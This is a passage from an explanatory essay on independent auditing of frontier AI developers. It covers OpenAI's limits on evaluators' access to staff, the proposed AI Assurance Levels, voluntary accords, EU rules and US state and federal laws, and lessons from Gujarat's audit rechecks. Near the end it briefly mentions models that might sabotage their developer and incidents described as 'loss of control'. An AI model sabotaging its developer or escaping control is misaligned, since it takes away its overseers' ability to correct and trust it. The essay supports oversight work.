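The tightest restrictions are on talking to staff. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team can speak with. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, says that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects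 to deepen the relationships over time.

The list of approved contacts answers part of the researchers' letter, because people on it now know they may talk, but it makes things worse for everyone else. An engineer who isn't on the list can't quietly tell an assessor that she thinks her team botched a test.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This is a fair restriction in one respect, because employees can be wrong and a stray remark shouldn't be published as a finding. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers can then treat the refusal as some evidence that the information would reflect badly on OpenAI, though OpenAI may also have innocent reasons to refuse.

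OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. The rule is good but will be hard to enforce, because much of the evidence for an unfavourable finding will be confidential.

Transluce's position shows how little bargaining power evaluators have. In September, its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the open letter in a personal capacity, asking for the same access as highly privileged employees. In November, Transluce accepted a pilot that, Mother Jones reports, gives it access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Transluce may have been right to accept, since it will learn more on those terms than by refusing. Every other evaluator can reason the same way, so the companies rarely need to offer more.

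### A proposal for professional auditors

In January 2026, before any of these disputes, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) set out how a regular auditing profession could work. Auditors would check developers' claims about safety and security, and judge their practices against outside standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including models used only internally, because a model can do harm even if it is never sold.

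The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine more of the company.

Level 1 matches best practice at the time, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At Level 2, which they want for the leading developers soon, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at company-wide risks. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At Level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything that mattered.

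Depending on the level of the audit, auditors would see the model's internals, its training processes, and the company's records of how it allocates computing power and what safety decisions it has made. They would also interview staff. Access to the most sensitive material could be limited to part of the audit team, on site and under strict confidentiality. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report even if the public got a shortened one. The report would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and a finding would lapse when those conditions changed, for example after a model update.

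To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry, in either direction. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This oversight is the closest the proposal comes to Gujarat's rechecks, although inspecting an auditor's work is a weaker check than repeating it.

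Who pays is still unsettled. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors, but they don't make any of these alternatives a condition of the scheme. Several contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for it but also know the practical difficulties better than most.

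### Promises and laws

The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 calls for them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". It is one page long and voluntary, and doesn't specify how the reviews should work. The wording doesn't guarantee that an auditor will see unreleased models or can contradict the company in public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements, which do cover some unreleased models, as supporting its commitments under the accord.

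European rules are more detailed but still leave developers a choice. NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them. The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already found safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could apply often, because there are few evaluators. The code also seems weak in practice for models that aren't on sale, since the European Commission failed to get access to Mythos Preview.

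Some US states have gone further than the federal government. Illinois is due to require annual audits from 2028. These audits are better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models, which it may replace several times between audits.

California's governor signed two bills in September, CNBC reports, one setting up a framework for "independent verification organisations" and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. The nonprofit Fathom proposed the organisations. Under its plan, the government would license private groups to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Licensing could keep out auditors who are plainly unqualified or compromised. But a registry doesn't make anyone hire an auditor, show her an unreleased model or let her publish what she finds. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bills, perhaps because they support them, or perhaps because the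 bills require little of them.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create similar organisations nationally. Fortune (2026) describes them as outside experts who would evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Their evaluations could cover unreleased models, because a framework that ignored those models wouldn't keep the risks within bounds. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators might depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

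Voluntary schemes have so far given reviewers more access inside companies than legal ones have. The four developers in METR's spring report shared their internal models without being legally required to, and METR says each approved what non-public information the report could disclose. Developers grant this access partly because they keep control over what is disclosed, so a law that removed that control might also have to compel access.

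A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over records to people it didn't choose, as happened with the Vioxx memo, but usually years after the decision the records concern. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, calling the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

### Too few auditors, leaks and box-ticking

The most practical objection to outside auditing is that few organisations can do it. Freedman puts the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because dozens of certified firms could do the same job. Perhaps only a handful of groups can judge whether a model would sabotage its developer, and a rule against working with two companies at once would leave even fewer of them available to each company.

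Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked in the nuclear industry, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have encountered the people they assess. Strict independence rules would therefore exclude some of the best candidates. Fortune argues that a legal requirement would create a market and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. That seems likely in the long run. Brundage and colleagues also want rapid growth, but they worry about its effect on quality. Auditors trained quickly may be able to follow a checklist without understanding the model well.

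Developers' fear of leaks is reasonable too. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under carefully controlled terms. Such terms can deter an evaluator from passing on secrets, but a second team of reviewers with the same access would help more with the disputes of autumn 2026, which were about evidence the evaluators wanted to publish.

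Box-ticking is harder to prevent, and Gujarat shows why a legal duty isn't enough. The state had required audits for more than a decade and could close plants that didn't submit one. Plants bought cheap reports, and the regulator assumed the reports were wrong and barely read them. A law that required AI developers to hire an auditor could have the same result if it let them choose the auditor, pay her and cut her report.

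The regulator's response mattered as well. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, which honest audits would now expose. No similar regulator acts on the findings of evaluators inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development.
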